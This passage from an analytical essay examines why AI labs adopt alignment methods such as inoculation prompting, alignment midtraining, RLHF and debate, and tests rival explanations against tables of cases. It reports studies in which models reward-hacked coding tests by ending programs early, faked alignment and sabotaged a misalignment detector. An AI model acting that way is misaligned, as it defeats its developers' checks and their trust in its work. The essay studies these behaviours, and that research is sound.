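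This explanation implies that inoculation prompts work better the more strongly they elicit the behaviour before training. The correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour and how well it worked was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases the team checked. In the fifth, which used a base model that didn't follow instructions well, none of the prompts elicited any cheating, but some still worked.

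It is harder to explain why adding the instruction to clean data, where the answers don't misbehave, did no significant harm to the model's performance on the main task. In *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, an online discussion of this result, a member of the project writes that the original theory now looks wrong. The team had expected the method to work by making the instructions match the behaviour that training reinforced. The new guess is that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona. The technique evidently works in some settings, but its inventors are unsure why.

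### Four tests on small models

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four datasets, each of which taught a useful skill together with a bad habit.

| Skill | Bad habit | Instruction added in training | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Hard-coding the result of the visible test | Pass only this test | More correct solutions and less cheating |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Giving high ratings whenever a review mentions ambience | Rate those reviews higher | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
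| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user, who was always right in the training data | Assume the user's answer is correct | Most such prompts reduced agreement with wrong answers, usually with a small loss of skill |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Abusing the other person | Write a mean reply | Four of five prompts made the replies less abusive |

Unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", worked much less well, so the benefit doesn't come simply from using different prompts in training and testing. Two of the four inoculation prompts left the model better at coding than before training even when every coding example contained a cheat, and all four did when half the examples were correct.

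In the arithmetic task, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective. Two of the six models tested also became more willing to misbehave when a prompt asked them to.

### From small models to Claude

These tests used supervised fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model can discover a way to cheat, and the reward then reinforces the cheating. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 study of this problem by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned. When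 the researchers asked it to help with the study's own code, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

After RLHF, the model behaved well in chats but was still misaligned in programming tasks. Inoculation prompting, which changes the system prompt during training to permit reward hacking, worked much better and greatly reduced the broader misbehaviour. Strict warnings against reward hacking made the misbehaviour worse, presumably because a model that cheated anyway was also learning to defy its instructions. Anthropic says it already uses inoculation prompting to train Claude, as a safeguard in case a model finds a cheat that nobody notices.

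Outside researchers have had mixed results replicating the experiment. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built an open version with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct code would fail and a model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, including scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated models also learned to cheat, but scored about the same as models that never had. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models they tested.

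Anthropic's use of inoculation prompting counts against the claim that a method must supply a reward or a label to be adopted, because a prompt supplies neither. A model that cheats earns the same reward whether or not the prompt permits cheating. The technique is useful only to a lab that already has a reward or a set of labels, but it adds no signal of its own, and Anthropic adopted it anyway. The evidence of adoption is weaker, because a company's statement that it uses a technique as a backstop doesn't show how much difference the technique makes.

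### Would it survive longer training?

In two of their four settings, Wichers and colleagues saw signs that inoculation became less effective as training went on. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's initial understanding of the prompt. This decline could be a serious problem for reinforcement learning at a lab's usual scale. Jose and Stastny's main runs lasted 24 steps of four problems each, whereas the final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training had 1,700 steps. A prompt that permits cheating can also lead a model to discover cheats sooner, which gives the reward more time to reinforce them. Anthropic's study used more realistic environments, but outsiders can't tell whether the benefit lasts through Claude's full training.

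*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation prompting with penalties for detected cheating, using a small Qwen model that could overwrite its own tests. The best of these methods performed about as well as training in an environment where cheating was impossible, without a significant increase in cheating. But results varied between runs, and penalties depend on a monitor that misses some cheats. Inoculation prompting doesn't need one, which helps explain why Anthropic would want it for undetected cheats.

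Inoculation may also hide a behaviour without removing it. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the behaviour tends to return when a new prompt puts the model into an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. Similarity of internal states predicted the relapses better than similarity of wording did. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in one family of models, but it suggests that a user who writes "just make the tests pass" might accidentally bring the cheating back.

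The method is harder to apply to real training data, which mixes good and bad examples. Inoculating clean data was mostly harmless in the 2025 tests, though it made the Reddit model worse at following instructions in general. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding the request only to examples that contain the unwanted trait and giving clean examples other prompts, some of which forbid the trait. This should stop the model from connecting its good habits with the inoculation prompt, but somebody has to sort the examples first. A lab that could sort them reliably might prefer to delete or penalise the bad ones, unless those also taught something useful.

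The prompt also has to describe the problem well enough. Jose and Stastny note that Jose found in earlier work that complex traits need specific inoculation prompts. A general permission to cheat may therefore fail against a subtle cheat that nobody has anticipated, which is where a backstop would be most valuable.

### Teaching models with stories about AI

Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including science fiction and technical papers about how AI might turn against people. A related hypothesis is that a model that has to act as an AI assistant might draw on these descriptions and behave accordingly. Alex Turner and others developed this idea, known as self-fulfilling misalignment, in essays before anyone tested it in a controlled pretraining experiment.

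In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. One received ordinary data and another received data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two received ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

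The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of these questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503.

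| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The last column is more convincing, because those models hadn't been trained on thousands of documents about the situations in the questions. The benefit also lasted through fine-tuning and DPO. Given a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, so a lab could try the method without pretraining a new model. The method lowered scores on seven tests of ability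 by an average of two to four percentage points.

After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs was less misaligned than the ordinary model, which doesn't fit a simple account of imitation. The test questions were much easier than real work, since the model only had to choose between two written options. Tice and colleagues did not test the models as agents or train them with the reinforcement learning that labs now use to teach reasoning.

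### Do labs train on such texts?

OpenAI tried the method on a model similar in size to its o4-mini and published mostly negative results in March 2026, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* The team trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

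On the two-option questions, the three models finished in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In chat tests, models trained on either kind of document were at least as well aligned as the untreated copy, and on one test the documents about bad behaviour helped more. Average scores on agent tasks did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment failures more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. OpenAI is still interested in other versions of the method, but doesn't report using any version on a released model.

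Anthropic trains Claude on such texts, including documents about its constitution. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, but OpenAI found that it faded.

The later training may explain the difference. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models given identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on documents about different specifications for their behaviour. Such documents can therefore affect how a model interprets its later training. But in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that this influence was easy to override. They trained a model on documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.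 When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After they replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter when asked.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a separate model that answered without reasoning, the documents increased charter-following by about 34 percentage points after fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues conclude that the documents help most when later training fully specifies the desired behaviour. Anthropic combines its documents with examples and rewards based on the same constitution, while OpenAI's experiment included no safety training for the documents to support. Baines and colleagues caution that labs' methods may differ from theirs.

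Two teams tried to combine documents with inoculation. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in training tasks. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, worse than models not trained on such documents. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success. They invented a token and used documents to teach a 120-billion-weight model that unsafe behaviour belonged only in contexts marked with it. They then included the token in the prompts while fine-tuning on dangerous advice. Without the token, the model later gave such advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. Prompts similar to those used in training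 could still reactivate the bad behaviour. In both studies, ordinary inoculation prompting, which only adds a sentence to a prompt, worked better than the documents.

Training on such documents is a weaker counterexample to the necessity claim than inoculation prompting is, because the documents count as a signal in the wider sense.

### Debate and amplification

Debate and amplification came from theoretical work on how people could supervise models that know more than they do. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. For example, the debaters might disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers when the judge has time to check only one. The first debater states a total for each half of the list. If the overall sum is wrong, at least one of these totals must be wrong, so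 the second debater picks a wrong one and asks the first to split that half again. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up to identify the false claim without adding up the list.

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model is then trained to produce the combined answer directly, so its copies can help better with harder questions.

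Debate and amplification both came with a training signal, since the judge's verdict is the reward in debate and the combined answer is a label in amplification. Neither can therefore be a counterexample to the necessity claim. There is no good public evidence that any lab routinely trains its released models with either method in full, which counts mildly against the sufficiency claim.

A simpler form has come closer to practice. An AI criticises an answer and a person judges the criticism, as in a debate that stops before the reply. In the experiment described in OpenAI's 2022 strategy, a model's criticism helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in ChatGPT's code, and said it was starting to use similar models to help label data for RLHF. It is unclear how far it went with this. The critic's comments in such a system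 help a person give a better label, which the reward model learns from, but they aren't used as the reward.

Labs have since handed much of the judging to AI, which reduces the need for methods built around a human judge, such as debate. DeepSeekMath-V2 resembles debate in one respect, because one model lists the faults in a proof and another checks whether they are real. But the two models don't argue with each other, and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

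### Theory that labs don't seem to use

Other theoretical work has no documented use in training released language models. Researchers on impact measures wanted to stop agents from causing needless side effects, such as a robot that breaks a vase because it is in the way. They proposed a reward of the form

$$R' = R-\lambda D$$

where $D$ measures how much the agent has changed the world compared with some baseline, such as doing nothing. This is a training signal, so the lack of one can't explain why labs don't use impact measures. A more likely reason is that nobody has a good way to calculate $D$ for a language model at work. A coding agent may have to change hundreds of files to do its job, and the harmful change might be a single deleted line. A simple count of changes would penalise the useful work far more than the mistake.

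Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described it in 2021 with the example of an AI that guards a diamond. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the AI may know about the theft while the people watching see nothing wrong. Developers could reward correct answers in 1,000 cases where people know the truth. But a model that predicts what people would believe would earn the same reward as a model that reports what it knows, because both would get all 1,000 right. Their answers would differ only in cases like the theft, where people believe something false.

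A reward that favoured the honest model would be most of the solution here, so without one there is no working method yet. We therefore can't say that labs passed over a method because it lacked a reward. Inoculation prompting also came without a reward, but developers could use it by adding a sentence to their prompts.

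## Do other explanations predict adoption better?

Anthropic uses inoculation prompting, which supplies no training signal. Debate and impact measures supply one, yet no lab is known to train its released models with them. A better explanation would correctly predict more of these cases. Labs might instead adopt methods that improve the product, methods with a low safety tax, rewards that remain reliable under heavy optimisation, or methods that their own staff developed.

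### Better products

According to the product explanation, a lab adopts an alignment method if customers prefer the resulting model, whether or not the lab cares about safety. The essay *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* argues that nearly all the major companies use RLHF, or a version with AI feedback, because competition requires it. If the product explanation is right, we would expect labs to leave out methods whose benefits customers never notice, even if those methods supply an excellent reward.

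Labs' publications give this explanation some support. In data collected by Strauss and colleagues, universities produced about 2.3 papers on generative AI for every one from the companies. The counts were nearly even on accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, with 28 papers from universities and 24 from companies. On misinformation, universities produced 53 and companies 8. Customers notice wrong answers, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. But Strauss and colleagues consider both areas neglected, and they think worries about catastrophic risk shaped the companies' priorities along with commercial incentives.

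### Low safety tax

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines a performance tax as the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned one, a development tax as the money and effort that alignment takes, and a time-to-deployment tax as the delay before release. Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by how much extra computation the aligned model needs to catch up. If the model has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model.

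Tice and colleagues explicitly predict that developers are more likely to implement a safety technique if it is simple to add and reduces general ability only a little. They give their own method as an example, since it only adds documents to the existing training data.

Tice and colleagues offer no evidence about what labs have adopted, but their method is a reasonable test of the claim that a low alignment tax leads to adoption. Anthropic trains Claude on similar texts, while OpenAI tried Tice and colleagues' documents and doesn't report using them on a released model. The tax was presumably low for both companies, but OpenAI had found little benefit, and a method with a low tax still has to be useful.

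*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, allows for this by comparing the safety a measure adds with the usefulness it takes away. Redwood expects this ratio to predict a developer's choices well when the people pushing for safety can pick the measures themselves. The ratio should predict much less when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because the company then has a reason to do whatever satisfies them. It may choose a measure that outsiders can easily understand and check over one that is more effective or reduces usefulness less. OpenAI began rewarding GPT-5 for avoiding sycophancy after users had complained about GPT-4o, so outside pressure may explain that reward as much as the small loss of usefulness does.

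RLHF doesn't fit the safety-tax explanation neatly. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to the original model, so for them the performance tax was negative. But Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and the process took OpenAI about nine months. Before that, according to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Geoffrey Irving's team had needed to build a lot of software to apply RLHF to language models.

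These costs later fell. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could reuse its data and code to produce a fairly good model within three months. He also thought most of the development cost didn't depend on the model's size. If aligning GPT-3 added 10% to its cost, the same work on a model ten times as expensive would add only 1%.

A lab that has already built the software for RLHF can add a new reward with little extra work. OpenAI, for example, added its rule-based rewards as extra terms in an existing sum. Training signals are easy to use today partly because labs adopted RLHF earlier. The safety-tax explanation is therefore hard to separate from the training-signal hypothesis, since both predict that labs will readily adopt new rewards.

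Another difficulty is that researchers measure different parts of the tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, which leaves out the engineering work. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists ways to prevent such a drop, including freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. Freezing them may preserve performance, but finding them and changing the training code takes engineering work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

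A lab may also be able to limit an expensive measure to the riskiest work. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* proposes reserving specialised agents for tasks that could lead to a catastrophe, which make up less than 1% of the total. If such an agent costs 20 times as much as the ordinary one and handles 1% of tasks, the average cost rises by only 19%. This is harder with a training method, because training changes the weights that a model uses for every task.

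### Rewards that are hard to hack

DeepSeek gave reward hacking as one reason for leaving process rewards out of R1. If reward hacking explains adoption more generally, we would expect labs to keep a reward only while the model's answers improve as the reward rises. We would also expect them to prefer checking answers with programs over using trained judge models, and to drop a judge model once other models learn to get high scores from it with bad answers.

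RLHF is again a poor fit for this explanation, because labs use reward models fitted to human preferences even though these models are easy to over-optimise. The explanation also can't be used to predict whether labs will adopt methods without a reward, such as inoculation prompting.

### Methods from inside the lab

To adopt a method, a lab needs someone to make it work in the lab's own training system, which the method's inventors can do more easily if they work there. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines ten worried employees at a company that doesn't take misalignment seriously. They can introduce measures themselves if these need few resources, but the company will undo any that make a colleague's work harder. Some commenters thought even this was too optimistic. One wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't affect everyone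 else's work. Another agreed, because systems at such companies often barely work, and a change must bring enough benefit to justify the risk of breaking them.

If insiders can barely manage this, outsiders should do much worse, so labs should mostly adopt methods they invented themselves. RLHF fits this prediction. Christiano and Irving developed it for language models at OpenAI, and some members of the team then began applying it to products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team.

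But Irving had joined OpenAI in 2017 intending to start with RLHF and then move on to debate. Some of the same people at OpenAI invented both methods, yet only RLHF is known to have been used to train released models, so employing a method's inventors evidently wasn't enough to get it adopted.

Labs also produce a large share of the best-known safety research, which makes their success rate hard to judge. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, a 2026 analysis of 521 papers and posts, found that labs contributed to 36% of the work with known affiliations and 52% of the highly cited work. By those figures, about 30% of the labs' contributions were highly cited, compared with 16% of everyone else's. A list of famous alignment methods will therefore contain many from labs, including some that the labs never used in training.

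### A forecast from 2024

In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) tried to predict labs' research from their incentives. Its researchers sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022 into nine approaches, and added two for which they found no papers. For each approach, they asked whether the research would help a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation, or make its systems more useful.

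Work on human feedback made up 39% of the papers, and IAPS thought its main attraction was making models more useful. Within this category, IAPS expected companies to favour methods like RLHF, which they could use immediately, over debate, which was mostly not ready. The training-signal hypothesis can't explain such a preference, because both methods supply a signal.

Interpretability made up about a quarter of the papers, although IAPS considered its commercial benefits indirect. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and IAPS suggested that the company's history and values might be the reason. IAPS had left values out of its analysis because its researchers couldn't tell how values would affect a company's choice of topics.

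One of the forecasts looks less accurate now. IAPS expected labs to have little reason to study "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models deliberately made to misbehave, because such work could alarm the public and wouldn't improve a product. Since then, Anthropic has published MacDiarmid and colleagues' study of a model that learned to cheat, and OpenAI has trained a model on documents about badly behaved AIs. Two studies don't show how common this work has become, and IAPS had allowed that Anthropic might continue it. But the Anthropic study also tested inoculation prompting, which the company now uses on Claude, so research with a weak commercial motive can evidently lead to a method that a lab adopts.

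More recent figures cover the whole field instead of the labs. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Agent foundations, research that tries to define concepts such as agency and optimisation mathematically, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. It supplies no training signal, does nothing for current products and has no obvious place in a training run, so most of the explanations would predict that labs don't train with it. Its absence from training therefore can't show which of those explanations is right.

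### Ten methods compared

A fairer comparison needs methods for which the explanations predict different outcomes. In the table below, "signal" has its wider sense. A method "improved the product" if tests showed a benefit that ordinary users would notice. It "fitted the pipeline" if a lab could use it, when it was new, without much new software or tuning. "Absorbed" means that at least one lab has described using the method on its released models, and "no" means only that there is no good public evidence of routine use.

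| Method | Supplied a signal | Improved the product | Fitted the pipeline | Resisted hacking | Came from inside | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rule-based rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Safe completions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Documents about AI behaviour | Yes | No | Yes | No reward to hack | Unknown | Yes |
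| Inoculation prompting | No | Unknown | Yes | No reward to hack | Unknown | Yes |
| Process rewards | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Constrained training with an adaptive multiplier | Yes | Unknown | No | Unknown | No | No |
| Probe rewards | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No | No |
| Debate | Yes | No | No | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Impact measures | Yes | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |

Several of these entries are judgement calls. Probe rewards count as improving the product because they reduced a small open model's false claims, though no lab has shown the same for its own product. Documents about AI behaviour do not count. Anthropic used them against misconduct it had seen only in tests, and Tice and colleagues measured a small loss of ability. The origin of those documents is "unknown" because Anthropic developed its own version of an idea that circulated in public essays. The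 origin of inoculation prompting is also unclear because several groups published work on it in 2025.

An explanation gets a hit when its column matches the last column and a miss when they differ. Unknown entries and methods without a reward to hack count as neither.

| Explanation | Hits | Misses | Not scored | Hits and misses after recoding two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 and 4 |
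| Better product | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 and 3 |
| Low safety tax | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 and 3 |
| Hard to hack | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 and 2 |
| Came from inside | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 and 1 |

The training-signal hypothesis is right about four of the ten methods, while a rule predicting that labs adopt every method would be right about five. Five of the hypothesis's six errors are methods that supplied a signal but that labs did not adopt. The sixth is inoculation prompting, which labs adopted although it supplied no signal. If only rewards counted as a signal, the hypothesis would also be wrong about the documents.

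The last column of the second table shows how the results change if two doubtful cases turn out differently. Anthropic describes inoculation prompting as a safeguard and may use it too little for the method to count as absorbed. OpenAI may train on process rewards without saying so. If both are true, the insider explanation replaces the safety-tax explanation as the best predictor, and the training-signal hypothesis rises from four hits to six.

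Recoding one other cell would help the safety-tax explanation. RLHF counts as its only miss because of the software and labour that OpenAI needed. If the tax included only the effect on performance, or only the small amount of computation in the final training runs, it would be low, and the explanation would have nine hits and no misses.

### How much the counts can show

Someone guessing by coin flips would get at least eight out of nine right only about 2% of the time, but that figure overstates the evidence for the safety-tax explanation if whoever filled in the table already knew the outcomes. People look harder for engineering problems in a method that labs rejected, and they easily conclude that a method labs adopted must have fitted.

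The ten cases are also methods that became well known, often because a lab used them or pointedly refused to, so they aren't a random sample. Only one supplies no signal, which makes the table a very weak test of the necessity claim. Rule-based rewards and safe completions have identical entries, come from the same company and serve almost the same purpose, so they are closer to one case than two. Probe rewards are so new that labs have had little time to adopt them.

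The explanations also overlap. The product and pipeline entries are both known for seven methods, and they agree on five. Of the other two, RLHF fits the product explanation better and the documents fit the safety-tax explanation better, so the explanations tie on these seven methods. The safety-tax explanation leads overall because of methods whose effect on the product is unknown or that don't have a clear pipeline entry. Better evidence about those methods could easily remove the lead.

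For four of the five absorbed methods, the evidence of adoption is a statement or paper from the lab itself. Among the sources used here, only RLHF also appears in a full technical report. A lab has more reason to announce a safety method that works than to admit it stopped using one, so some entries may be out of date.

### A cheap signal that is hard to hack

The process-reward case suggested a combined explanation: a signal leads to adoption only if it is easy to use and hard to hack. To test this, we can predict that labs will adopt the methods that have a signal, fit the pipeline and resist hacking, and won't adopt the rest. The documents meet the last condition because they contain no reward to exploit.

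This account makes a definite prediction for seven of the ten methods, and five of those predictions are correct. Having a training signal predicts only two of the same seven correctly, so the extra conditions help considerably. But fitting the pipeline predicts six correctly on its own. The combined account wrongly predicts that labs would not adopt inoculation prompting, which has no signal, or RLHF, which was neither cheap nor hard to hack.

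The condition about hacking rules out no additional methods in this test, because both methods known to be easy to hack, RLHF and process rewards, had already failed the condition about cost. It would be circular to infer from labs' continued use of rule-based rewards and safe completions that these methods resist hacking well enough, because the condition is supposed to predict whether labs use them.

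A more plausible version compares a signal with the lab's alternatives for the same task. RLHF could be worth the expense because OpenAI had no program to check open-ended answers, whereas DeepSeek could use a program to check answers instead of using process rewards. With this change, the account correctly predicts six of the seven cases, all except inoculation prompting.

However, anyone can revise an account to fit RLHF and process rewards after seeing them, so the sixth hit is no evidence for the new version. Researchers could test the condition about hacking more fairly by training models on rule-based rewards and GPT-5's safety reward for much longer than usual and measuring quality separately. If the reward kept rising while quality fell, and OpenAI had no better alternative, the strict account would be wrong about why OpenAI uses these rewards, but the comparative account could still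 be right.
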